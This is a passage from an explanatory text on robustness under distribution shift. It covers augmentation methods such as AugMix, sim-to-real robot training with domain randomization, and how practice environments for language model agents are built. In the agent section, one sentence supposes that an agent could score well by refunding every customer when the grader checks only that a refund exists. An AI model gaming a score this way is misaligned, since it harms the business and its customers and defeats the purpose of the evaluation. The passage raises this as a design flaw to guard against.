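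Published recipes can specify ranges in detail. For voice assistants at home, *Speech Enhancement for Wake-Up-Word detection in Voice Assistants* (2021) used simulated rooms of 2 to 4.5 by 2 to 5.5 metres, microphones 0.5 to 2 metres above the floor, and noises such as television and music. *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR* (2020) added recorded noise at 0 to 40 dB with 40% probability and echo with 20% probability, and chose these settings by their results on validation data. *Analysis of DNN Speech Signal Enhancement for Robust Speaker Recognition* (2018) used 223 noise recordings and 396 rooms for training and kept 40 other noises and 40 other rooms for development. This split prevents a model from getting a good development score by memorizing particular rooms.

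To test how realistic simulated echo is, Saini and colleagues measured 44 impulse responses in an office and simulated the same 44. The office variously had bare brick walls, furniture or sound-absorbing panels. Fifteen leading speech recognizers got an average of 29.0% of words wrong with the measured echo and 27.7% with the simulated echo. The typical difference per system was 1.7 percentage points, but it reached 12.7 for some less robust systems. The comparison covers only one office, and all but one of the researchers work for Treble Technologies, which sells the simulator.

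Imitated echo can also help in training. *Efficient learning-based sound propagation for virtual and real-world audio processing applications* (2024) estimated impulse responses from 300 distant recordings of meetings and applied them to clean headset speech. Training on the resulting speech reduced the word error rate on real distant recordings by 12%.

Convolution with a fixed impulse response still doesn't reproduce the way people raise their voices in noisy rooms, interrupt one another and walk around. At similar noise levels, a moving speaker added between 1.3 and 2.7 points to the average error in Saini and colleagues' tests.

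### Generated images and text

When nobody has a good formula for a condition, a generative model can produce the altered copy. *UDAPose* (Chen, Ai and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for a model that locates people's joints in dark photographs, which are difficult to label because the people are barely visible. The researchers started with labelled, well-lit photographs and used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make dark versions. An unlabelled dark photograph supplied the style, and an added module copied its fine noise into the new image. The dark versions kept the original joint labels.

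They tested the models on 360 real night photographs from two cameras, and on photographs taken through a filter that cut the light by a factor of 100. The scores are average precision, out of 100:

| Training method | Hard filtered photographs | Night, first camera | Night, second camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-lit photographs only | 0.4 | 11.3 | 13.4 |
| Brightness values matched to dark photographs | 1.3 | 15.1 | 11.4 |
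| Generated dark images | 25.3 | 48.9 | 45.6 |
| Generated dark images and a modified joint model | 28.0 | 55.0 | 47.9 |

Matching brightness alone hardly helped, and it lowered the score on the second camera. ELLA, a stronger handmade method that adds Gaussian noise, scored 48.5 and 43.5 on the night photographs. The generated images alone beat ELLA by only 0.4 and 2.1 points on those photographs, but by 8.1 points on the hard filtered set. Most of the full system's advantage over ELLA at night came from the modified joint model. Changing the source photographs made a larger difference. Another collection, with about six times as many well-lit photographs, raised the full system's night scores to 70.5 and 69.7.

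Two driving studies also trained models on generated images and tested them on real photographs. *HG-Lane* (2026) trained a lane detector on generated snow, rain, fog, night and dusk scenes, then tested it on 200 newly collected photographs of each condition. Compared with training on the same amount of original data, the overall F1 score, which combines missed lanes and false detections, rose from 53.0 to 68.5. The score at night rose from 22.5 to 60.0, but in rain only from 74.8 to 77.6. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), generated night and rain images helped the most. The study also trained models on real photographs of one kind of weather at a time. Fog was the only condition for which photographs of other weather (snow and rain) helped more than photographs of the condition itself. The images that look most like a condition to a person may therefore not be the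 most useful ones for training.

Generated images are a poor replacement for a whole dataset. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs scored 80.1% on clean images and 56.3% on noisy ones, while one trained on generated images scored 42.9% and 5.1%. The researchers attribute the second model's lack of robustness to its training images, because real photographs already contain noise and other flaws that generated ones currently don't.

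A team can generate text in the same way. If an agent's training requests are all in English, the team can use a language model to translate them into Chinese and keep the same tool calls. A Chinese speaker should check a sample to see whether the tool calls are still correct and the requests are realistic. A tool call may be wrong if, for example, the translation has turned a product name into an ordinary word. The requests may also be too polished, since real customers abbreviate, make typing errors and mix languages.

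### AugMix

All these methods require a team to know which condition it wants to imitate. AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, developed for image classifiers, is meant for changes that nobody has foreseen. It alters each training image as follows:

1. Build three chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colours. Choose the operations and their strengths at random.
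2. Apply each chain to the original image, which gives three altered images.
3. Average the three with random weights that add up to 1.
4. Blend the average with the original, again in a random proportion.
5. Repeat the whole procedure to get a second altered version.
6. Train the model to classify the original correctly and to give similar predictions for all three versions.

The blending lets AugMix produce varied images that still resemble the original. A long chain of operations would soon make the picture unrecognizable. For step 6, the researchers add a penalty to the usual loss:

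loss(p₀, y) + λ × JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

Here p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the model's predicted probabilities for the original and the two altered versions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the mean Kullback-Leibler divergence of the three predictions from their average. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. If the parcel model gave "damaged" probabilities of 90%, 90% and 30%, the divergence would be about 0.19.

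The researchers tested AugMix on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths each to ImageNet's test photographs. They excluded any operation from AugMix that overlapped with these corruptions. The usual score divides a model's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the results. For a ResNet-50, AugMix lowered this score from 80.6% to 68.4% and also lowered the error on ordinary images from 23.9% to 22.4%.

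Each part of the method lowered the error rate on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. The rate was 26.9% with standard training, 17.0% with random chains alone, and 14.7% with random chains and the penalty. With blending but no penalty it was 13.1%, and with both it was 11.2%. These were record results in 2019, and later methods have improved on them, but *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes data augmentation as a dominant approach to this problem.

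### Similarity between augmentations and corruptions

A test may be unfair even if its corruptions are left out of training. AugMix never blurs an image, but averaging several shifted copies of one produces a result that looks like motion blur. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, investigated how much of augmentation's success comes from such resemblances.

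They trained a model with every subset of nine simple operations, which gave 512 augmentation schemes. To compare a scheme with a corruption, they measured how each transformation changes the internal features of a separate network, averaged over 100 images. They defined the distance between the two as the distance from the corruption's average effect to that of the closest of 100,000 transformations sampled from the scheme. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, though not for brightness, models trained with closer schemes tended to have lower error on the corruption, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

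They then built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, with strengths chosen to make the new set about as hard for a model with standard training. The table shows average error rates for a ResNet-50:

| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of operations) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
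| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |

On ImageNet-C, AugMix and Patch Gaussian outperform standard training by 8.9 and 8.8 points, respectively. On a new set of corruptions dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, AugMix's advantage shrinks to 5.3 points and Patch Gaussian's to 1.1. Several robust models that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline on the new set, so it doesn't seem to be harder in general.

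Training examples that resemble deployment conditions can be useful even when they are rare. In one experiment, models trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (random bright and dark pixels) kept a low error on impulse noise until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

### Imitation or variety

These results support imitating known conditions. If the parcel team knows that its problem is dim light, realistic dim photographs should help more than rotations and colour changes. But the team's list of conditions may be incomplete, and a wide variety of changes is more likely to include something similar to a condition it missed. In Mintun and colleagues' tests, the broader methods kept more of their advantage on dissimilar corruptions. Adding many dissimilar operations also raised the error much less than adding a few similar ones lowered it, so variety did little harm. Developers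 also rely on variety when they randomize a robot's simulator or add tool definitions to an agent's chat tasks.

But too much variety can remove useful information. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers that have to work in new places, such as one that identifies animals photographed by fixed wildlife cameras. The exact arrangement of trees behind an animal doesn't help identify it at a new location, but the habitat does, because an African elephant is very unlikely to appear in a Guatemalan forest. Randomizing every background would remove the habitat information too, so Gao and colleagues pasted each animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that had photographed its species.

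They did something similar for two other tasks. For tissue slides, they varied the colour of the stain, which differs between hospitals, without changing the shapes of the cells. For bird calls, they pasted each call onto recordings from the same region. Compared with the best earlier methods, scores rose from 33.3% to 36.5% on new wildlife cameras, from 75.3% to 90.5% on new hospitals and from 31.8% to 37.8% on new microphones.

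Their analysis of a simple linear model shows why more data from the same places may not have the same effect. With only three training hospitals, a stain colour may happen to correlate with tumours. Thousands of extra slides from those hospitals would repeat the coincidence, but varying the colour of the training slides breaks the link between colour and tumours.

A sensible plan for the parcel team is to imitate the conditions in its operational domain as well as it can, add mild general variations, and keep those variations only if they don't increase the error on real photographs.

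### How augmentation fails

The first danger is that a change alters the correct answer. Hendrycks and colleagues show an example in which swapping the colours of a bird turns it into another species. In the parcel data, heavy darkening can hide a dent, so the model learns to call a photograph "damaged" when it shows no sign of damage. To find such cases, the team can have people label a sample of altered photographs without seeing the originals. If their labels match the original ones for 98% of photographs darkened by a factor of four but only 80% of those darkened by a factor of twelve, the strongest setting is too strong for training.

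Augmentation can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, Stylized ImageNet, which repaints photographs in the style of other pictures, lowered a ResNet-50's corruption score from 80.6% to 73.3% (lower is better) but raised its error on clean photographs from 23.9% to 27.2%. Whether such a loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on the deployment mix. Suppose augmentation raises the parcel model's error on bright photographs from 2% to 3% and lowers it on dim ones from 15% to 10%. On the training mix, the overall error rises from 3.3% to 3.7%, so the change looks like a mistake. On the deployment mix, it falls from 7.2% to 5.8%.

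The hardest failure to notice is when a model scores well on artificial changes without improving on real ones. If the team darkens its test photographs with the same code it used on its training photographs, both sets will share any flaw in the imitation. The model might then get 6% of the darkened photographs wrong but 14% of those actually taken in dim light.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the two kinds of test for models that label every pixel of a street scene. Across models, the average score on 15 artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with the score on real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night. For single conditions, the correlation between artificial and real was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog. Artificial frost correlated better with real fog, at 0.68. Artificial brightness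 changes had a correlation of only 0.27 with real night, which is less surprising because the benchmark's brightness corruption makes images brighter. Even a high correlation shows only that the two tests rank models similarly, so a team can't use it to work out what its error will be in real snow.

A team can also test the effects of real variation in light and camera settings directly. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes ImageNet-ES, a dataset made by photographing images with a physical camera under different lighting, exposure times and other settings instead of altering the files. The parcel team can do the same on a small scale by photographing a few hundred labelled parcels in the dim area. It must not use those photographs for training or for choosing augmentation settings.

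## Training robots and vehicles in simulation

Developers often train robots and vehicles in a simulator, which calculates the result of whatever action the system tries. They do this because they can't edit a recording of a robot to show the result of a different action, as they can edit a photograph to make it darker. If the robot had pushed an object harder, the object would have ended up somewhere else, and the recording doesn't show that outcome. In the simulator, the system learns a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into actions.

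### Where simulators go wrong

Contact is a common source of error in simulators, because a tiny error in an object's position can cause a large error in the force on it. For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used a physics engine that lets objects sink slightly into each other under pressure. In early trials, their simulated cube jammed too easily, so they bevelled the edges of its 19-millimetre pieces by about 1.4 millimetres.

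Friction changes with dust and wear, but a simulator may use one fixed value for each pair of surfaces. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) lists other effects that simulators of the time left out, such as bending parts, play in the gears and moving fluids. Simulated cameras also lacked the detail and noise of real ones.

Delays matter more at higher speeds. A car at 15 metres per second travels 3 metres in 0.2 seconds, so if a simulator applies the brakes 0.2 seconds too early, every stopping distance from that speed is 3 metres too short.

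People's behavior is harder to simulate than a car's brakes. A driving simulator can replay a real pedestrian's recorded movements, but that pedestrian may have crossed only because the real car slowed down. If the simulated car keeps going, the recorded pedestrian will still step in front of it. To avoid this, developers need a model of how people react, which introduces its own errors.

Developers have three main remedies: they fit the simulator to measurements, randomize its settings, and finish training on real data.

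### Fitting the simulator to measurements

Suppose a robot has to push a puck so that it stops after exactly 1 metre. A puck that leaves the robot's hand at speed v slides a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². If the simulator uses a friction of 0.5, the robot learns a push of 3.13 m/s. If the real friction is 0.6, the puck stops at 0.83 metres.

To fit the simulator, the team can push the real puck at 2 m/s and measure how far it slides. If the average is 0.34 metres, the formula gives a friction of 0.6, and the robot can learn the correct push of 3.43 m/s. When the simulator has more settings, the team uses system identification, which means recording the real system's response to a series of commands, giving the simulator the same commands, and adjusting the settings until the two responses are as close as possible.

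Akkaya and colleagues calibrated their simulated robot hand by sending identical commands to it and the real hand, then adjusting the simulator's parameters to minimize the difference in joint positions. This was not enough, because the simulated finger had the wrong structure. Its two outer joints moved by about the same amount, while in the real finger the joint nearer the palm bent first. The team added a simulated tendon and pulleys to reproduce this, and the policies trained in the corrected simulator performed significantly better.

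A simulator can also fit the measurements because two errors cancel out. Suppose the robot's hand moves 5% slower than commanded. The puck then slides only 0.31 metres in the test, and a team that assumes the hand moved at the commanded speed will calculate a friction of 0.66 instead of 0.6. Once someone repairs the hand, the errors will no longer cancel out, and the robot will push the puck 11 centimetres too far.

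Tests under varied conditions can separate possible causes of a gap between simulation and reality. Suppose a real car needs 3 metres more than a simulated one to stop from 15 m/s. At 25 m/s, the difference will be 5 metres if the cause is a delay in the brakes, because it grows in proportion to speed, or 8.3 metres if the cause is weaker braking, because it grows with the square of the speed.

Some settings are impossible to identify from a robot's normal operation. Benjamin Recht explains why in *Reticulating Splines*, a post on his blog argmin. An expensive robot always runs with its basic controllers on, for safety, so engineers only see the robot and controllers together. Suppose a joint's position error x becomes ax + bu at the next step, where u is the controller's correction, and the controller always sets u = −0.5x. A robot with a = 1 and b = 1 halves its error at each step, and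 so does one with a = 1.1 and b = 1.2, so engineers can't distinguish the two however much data they collect with this controller. But if a new policy sets u = −1.9x, the first robot multiplies its error by −0.9 at each step and gradually settles, while the second multiplies it by −1.18 and swings further each time.

### Randomizing the simulator

If a team can only narrow a simulator setting down to a range, it can train the policy across the whole range. In domain randomization, the simulator draws new settings at random for each training run. Teams hope that the policy will then handle the real world as it would one more variation.

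Suppose the simulator draws the puck's friction with the floor uniformly from 0.4 to 0.6. If the robot has to use one fixed push, the push with the smallest average squared error is 3.09 m/s. The puck then lands between 0.81 metres, at a friction of 0.6, and 1.22 metres, at a friction of 0.4. The typical (root-mean-square) error over the whole range is 11.7 centimetres, compared with 12.0 centimetres for the original push of 3.13 m/s, which the robot learned at a fixed friction of 0.5. Randomization hardly helps here because no single push is accurate across the whole range of friction.

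Letting the robot see where the puck stopped and try again helps much more. If a push of 3.13 m/s sends the puck 0.83 metres, the friction coefficient must be 0.6, and the next push should be 3.43 m/s. If the robot mismeasures the first distance by 1 centimetre, its second push will be off by only about 1.2 centimetres. Training at a single friction value does not reward a policy for learning this correction, but training on many values does, provided that the policy can remember its earlier pushes.

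Memory is less important when one answer can be right under every setting. For example, a cube's position doesn't depend on its colour, so a vision model that locates cubes can learn to ignore colour. Tobin and colleagues trained a network entirely on simulated images to locate simple objects on a table. They randomized the camera position, lights, clutter and surface textures without trying to make the images realistic. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checks.

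On 480 real webcam images, the average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated ones. That was accurate enough for a robot to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Without clutter in the training images, the error on cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Keeping the camera in one position during training raised the error on uncluttered scenes from 1.3 to 2.0 centimetres, and leaving out random image noise made almost no difference. The network needed at least 1,000 different textures to do well.

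### The Rubik's cube hand

Two years later, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI used randomization to train a human-like robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. Their vision model's results show that a simulated score can be very misleading. Without randomization, the model's average error in judging the cube's orientation was 4° in simulation and 129° in reality. With randomization, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

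For the hand's movements, choosing the ranges by hand had taken months in an earlier project. The team therefore developed automatic domain randomization, which works as follows:

1. Start with one simulated environment, using settings measured on the real robot.
2. Pick one setting, such as the size of the cube, and fix it at the upper or lower end of its current range. Draw the others at random from theirs.
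3. Test the policy there and save the score.
4. Once there are enough scores for that end of the range, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, widen the range. If it is below a low threshold, narrow it.
5. Continue training the policy on the new ranges, and repeat.

By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams. Real gravity barely varies, but Akkaya and colleagues hypothesized that a policy has to learn to adapt when there are too many environments for it to memorize a solution to each.

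The training took several months and used the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience. The test required 43 successful moves in a row, the number needed to unscramble a thoroughly scrambled cube. A separate program worked out the moves, so the hand only had to carry them out. In ten trials, the best policy averaged 26.8 moves and completed all 43 twice. A policy trained with hand-chosen randomization ranges averaged 1.8, though it had much less training. A policy trained for the same amount with automatic randomization averaged 3.8.

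These results relied on a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. Using cameras alone, the best policy averaged 12.8 moves and never completed the sequence.

The policy appeared to adapt while it worked. In simulation, it took about 1.6 seconds longer to turn the whole cube over the first time than later in a trial, and clearing its memory slowed it down again. The researchers also trained a small network to predict the cube's properties from the policy's memory. After a few seconds, this network predicted with more than 80% accuracy whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions of the cube's mass were much worse, possibly because mass matters less for the task.

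### When randomization should work

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyzes these questions mathematically. It models the simulator as a set of M possible worlds, such as M different values of friction, and assumes that one of them matches the real world. The policy is not given the identity of that world, but it has been trained to earn the best possible average reward across the set. The gap is how much less reward it earns in the real world than the best policy for that world would. In the worst case, the gap is proportional to H, the number of steps in the task.

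Suppose that in each world, a suitable policy can get from any situation to any other within an average of D steps. The gap is then at most on the order of

D × √(M³ H log(MH))

The total loss grows roughly with the square root of the task length H, so the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. For a task 100 times as long, the bound on the total loss is only a little over 10 times as high. When every pair of worlds differs noticeably somewhere, the policy can identify the real one early, and the total loss grows even more slowly.

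The result depends on the policy having memory. Without memory, the policy can't identify which world it is in, and in the worst case it keeps losing reward at the same rate. The formula includes D because mistakes must also be recoverable. For example, a robot can learn from pushing a puck too weakly, but not if it pushes its only puck off the table.

Real settings such as friction vary continuously, so the simulator will never draw exactly the right value. Chen and colleagues therefore replace M with the probability of drawing a world close to the real one, and the bound grows as that probability falls. If the simulator draws friction from 0.4 to 0.6 and "close" means within 0.01, the probability is 10%. With ten independent settings like this, the probability is one in ten billion, and the bound is too large to use as a forecast. Yet the robot hand did well with very wide ranges, so the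 theory is more useful for identifying what randomization requires than for predicting how well it will work.

*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) attributes part of this weakness to uniform randomization ignoring real data the team already has. The paper studies a way to combine fitting and randomizing, which uses recorded data to concentrate the random settings on plausible values. But there is still no reliable rule for choosing the ranges. According to *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025), that choice and the amount of mismatch a policy can tolerate remain poorly understood.

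Settings can also depend on each other. Recht warns that a controller may seem stable when engineers vary each error independently, yet fail when the errors occur together. If a dusty floor both lowers friction and makes a robot's wheel sensors less accurate, the team should simulate both changes together during training.

### Finishing on real data

Some differences between simulation and reality will remain after fitting and randomizing. A team can reduce them by training further in the real world, but often nothing there automatically scores the robot's attempts. Hathaway, Rastegarpanah and Stolkin, of Aston University and the University of Birmingham, had this problem with a robot arm that cuts materials with a circular saw. They published their solution in *End-to-end example-based sim-to-real RL policy transfer based on neural stylisation* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026).

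They first trained a policy on 32,000 simulated cuts with randomized material properties. The policy controlled the saw's speed along the cut, its depth and the stiffness of the arm. They then adapted it with sensor recordings from 148 real cuts:

1. They split the simulated and real recordings into two-second pieces.
2. For each simulated piece, they found the most similar real one.
3. They altered the simulated piece until its fine patterns resembled the real one's while the main course of events stayed the same. This is an adaptation of neural style transfer, which can repaint a photograph in the style of a painting.
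4. They trained the policy to respond to the altered readings with the action it had originally chosen for the unaltered ones.

This is a form of data augmentation, so the original action has to remain correct for the altered readings.

The researchers tested the policies on foam, cardboard, corrugated plastic, mica and aluminium. On flat surfaces, the adapted policy finished 0.33 seconds sooner than the original, strayed 1.5 millimetres less from its path, and put 1.3 newtons less force on the saw. On curved surfaces, it finished 0.41 seconds sooner, but the differences in path and force weren't statistically significant.

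In a third test, the planned path was 1 millimetre too deep. The adapted policy was again faster, but path and force did not improve significantly. Hathaway and colleagues suggest that the deeper path also changes the right action for a given reading. Augmentation can't correct this kind of change, which is called concept shift.

The new method wasn't significantly faster than the group's earlier one in any of the three tests, and its movements were less smooth. The earlier method used only 14 real cuts but built in more assumptions about the physics. The results support adapting a policy with a modest amount of real data, but they don't show that this is the best way to do it.

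A team can also use real trials to improve the simulator. It deploys the robot, finds out what went wrong, adds the missing effect to the simulator and trains again. Recht jokingly calls this "sim2real2sim2real". The method works only if the first failures do little damage, so it suits a puck better than a car.

### Testing the simulator

Developers also use simulators to compare policies before trying them on a real robot. To check whether they can trust the comparison, they run several policies both in the simulator and on the robot. The robot hand project did this with a simpler task, turning a block to one position after another. The score is the average number of successes in a row, up to 50, over 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones.

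| Policy | Simulated score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from the earlier project | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| Hand-chosen ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic ranges, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic ranges, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, extra large | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic ranges, largest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains three ways to summarize such results, including two correlations for which 1 means perfect agreement. The Pearson correlation (0.69 for this table) measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation (0.75) does the same for the policies' ranks.

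The third measure, mean maximum rank violation, shows how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are, which neither correlation does. For each policy, the team finds every other policy that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest difference in real score between them. The team then averages these differences over all the policies. Zero means that the simulator made no ranking mistakes. Here the average is 3.3 successes, or 0.07 when scores are divided by 50.

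Most of the ranking error comes from one pair of policies. The policy trained on the hand-chosen ranges scored 42.5 in simulation and 2.7 in real trials, while the policy trained on the large automatic ranges scored 40.5 and 13.3. A team that relied on the simulator would therefore choose the worse policy. The simulated test used the hand-chosen ranges, so it favoured the policy trained on them. The other ranking mistakes involve real differences of 1.3 successes or less, which could easily be chance with only ten trials per policy.

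A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still score them inaccurately. If three policies succeed 80%, 85% and 90% of the time in simulation but 40%, 45% and 50% in reality, both correlations are 1 and the rank violation is 0. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, therefore also reports the mean bias error, which is the average simulated score minus the average real one. This error is 40 percentage points in the example above and 27 of a possible 50 successes for the robot hand.

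The first row of the table also shows how quickly a policy's results can go out of date. The same policy averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand in the earlier project, but only 4.0 when the team tested it again, after both the hand and the simulator had changed.

Recent simulators have achieved much higher correlations. Some are world models, which learn from video to predict what a robot's cameras will see after each action, instead of calculating it from equations. *RoboWorld* (2026) used one to repeat the tests behind RoboArena, a ranking of policies on real robots. For eight policies, the Pearson correlation with the real ranking was 0.989 and the Spearman correlation 0.970. The correlation rose with the number of trials. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) also reports ranking eight versions of a policy accurately under ordinary conditions. *WorldComposer*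 (2026), which builds simulated copies of real scenes, reports a correlation of 0.91 across three tasks.

These figures depend on which policies the researchers compare. If some are very poor and others excellent, almost any simulator can distinguish them, and the correlation will be high. A developer usually has to choose between two similar versions, which is harder. The real-world scores are also uncertain. *PolaRiS* (2025) set up six environments in both simulation and reality and ran each policy 20 times in each real one. For a policy that succeeds half the time, 20 runs give a standard error of 11 percentage points. Two policies' success rates would have to differ by about 30 points for tests in a single environment to separate them reliably.

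Comparing simulated and real results is also difficult, because someone has to physically recreate each simulated scene with the same objects and camera positions. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) did this for only one of its tasks, putting a carrot on a plate, with three policies. Two succeeded both in simulation and in reality, and the third failed in both. This agreement is encouraging, but it is little evidence about the other tasks.

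For a vehicle, a team can begin by replaying the steering and braking commands from real drives in the simulator and comparing the simulated car's path with the recorded one. This tests the car's physics but not the behaviour of other road users. That needs a separate comparison of simulated and real drivers, for example of how often they give way and how much space they leave. Both tests should use roads that the team didn't use to fit the simulator.

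### How much detail a simulator needs

Timothy Lee, in the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that a task's suitability for simulation depends mainly on what the robot has to touch. The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the company reports that the real robot then walked without any adjustments. Hammering a nail transfers much less well. A floor stays still when a robot steps on it, but a hammer shifts in the hand, and a small error in those forces can teach the robot a technique that fails in reality. Lee believes that most economically valuable robot tasks are more like hammering. Nobody can yet simulate a rope or a half-full glass of wine accurately enough to train a robot on it, he writes, let alone a person. (He makes the same argument about office work.)

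Recht doesn't think that adding detail to a simulator always helps. He describes a paper on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car's motion, updated at a low rate, worked as well as a more accurate one. A complicated system often behaves simply when a controller can observe and influence only a few things about it. Simple simulators also run faster, which allows more practice for the same money. But Recht also thinks a model "needs to be perfect in exactly the right places", and engineers usually can't know those places in advance.

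The robot hand results give some support to both views. Handling a Rubik's cube is closer to hammering than to walking, yet the policy learned it from a roughly adjusted model of the cube and wide randomization. But it completed the full test in only two of ten trials, and a more accurate model of the fingers had helped significantly. Tobin and colleagues' simulated checkered tables looked nothing like real ones, but the shapes and positions of the objects had to be right.

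The puck is a simple example. Its mass doesn't appear in the formula for sliding distance, so weighing it more precisely would add detail to the simulator without improving the push. But an error of 0.1 in the friction coefficient changes where the puck stops by 17 centimetres. A team can look for such sensitive settings by varying each setting separately in simulation and checking how much the policy's score changes, then focus on measuring the ones that matter most.

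The method can't find an effect that the simulator leaves out. If the real table slopes slightly and the simulated one is always level, changing the simulated friction, mass or camera won't reveal the slope. The team will find it only by pushing a real puck in several directions.

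## Building training environments for language model agents

Many developers train language model agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times in a practice environment, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The agent learns whatever works in that environment, so a flaw there can mislead it, just as a simulator with the wrong friction misleads a robot.

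Some companies now invent businesses for agents to practise in, according to the radio station WOWO's summary of a report in *The Atlantic*. For example, the technology company Turing made up a pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep, whose fictional employees have salaries, personal lives and duties. Simulated workplaces like this come with financial records, performance reviews, internal emails and office gossip. Former lawyers, investment bankers and management consultants help recreate more specialized work. One simulated case, a wrongful-death lawsuit against an assisted-living facility, has more than 100 fictional documents, including Medicaid records and a death certificate.

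### The parts of an environment

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) formally define an environment in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. At each step, the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent may receive a reward R(s, a). The agent never sees the state directly, only an observation o, which has probability O(o | s, a).

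In an invented task, an agent at Cirrus Sleep has to refund a customer for a torn pillow. The state includes the order records and whatever the customer knows and wants. An action is a message to the customer or a call to the refund tool, and an observation is the customer's reply or the tool's output. People who build the environment will find it more practical to divide it into five parts: the task, the tools, the state, the user and the scoring. Each can differ from deployment in its own way.

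The task is the request, along with any rules the agent must follow. Because a program has to score it, a training task usually has one right outcome and includes everything the agent needs to get there. Real customers may ask for two things at once, leave out the order number or want something that company policy forbids. The mix of tasks can also differ from deployment. If refunds make up 10% of training tasks and 40% of real ones, this is covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs between training and deployment.

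Practice tools tend to respond at once and in the documented format, while real ones time out or change their format after an update. If each call fails 2% of the time and a task takes 20 calls, the agent will meet at least one failure in 33% of tasks (1 − 0.98²⁰). An agent trained with tools that never fail has never had to decide whether to retry a call. Retrying can be the wrong choice, because a refund tool may time out after it has sent the money.

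A practice database usually starts tidy and resets after every attempt. In a real company, the agent finds duplicate records and work that a colleague left half finished, and if it refunds a customer twice, the second refund remains after the task ends. Agents can also learn bad habits from invented details. Employees at the fictional company Cirrus Sleep often burn out and rarely take time off, and WOWO mentions a concern that agents could pick up unhealthy workplace norms. An agent that practised scheduling there might learn to leave out holidays.

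A second language model, called a user simulator, normally plays the customer, with written instructions about what the customer wants. A program may score the agent by comparing the final database with the expected one, or a language model may grade the conversation. If the program checks only that a refund exists, the agent can score well by refunding everyone.

Li, Jin and colleagues say that an environment needs correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real setting. They consider methods for checking correctness well established and the other three qualities under-researched. A team can start to assess fidelity by taking a few hundred pilot sessions and checking, for each of the five parts, whether its environment could have produced what happened. If 8% of real customers change their minds halfway through and no simulated customer does, the team can add simulated customers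 who do.

### Simulated customers and real ones

The user is the hardest of the five parts to imitate. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured how far simulated customers differ from people. They used τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which an agent helps airline passengers and online shoppers, usually played by a language model. The researchers had 451 people play the customers instead, in 165 tasks, with three separate groups covering every task. They also ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

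To compare the two kinds of customer, they counted features of the customers' messages, such as the share that contain a polite word. If a feature has the value M for a simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 when the two values match and lower when they differ. For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of messages from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, so the score is 100 × 2 × 1 / 30 ≈ 7. People were polite in 15.3% of messages and GPT-4o in 49%, which gives a score of 48.

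Averages of these scores give four measures of behaviour: communication style (D1), how the customer gives out information (D2), how the customer asks for or offers clarification (D3) and reactions to errors (D4). A fifth measure compares how often the agent succeeds with each kind of customer. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, took the difference between the two success rates at each level, and averaged the differences, weighted by the number of tasks. They call the result the expected calibration error (ECE). For the sixth measure, Eval, people and simulators filled in a survey about the agent, and the score falls as their answers diverge. The User-Sim Index is the mean of all six:

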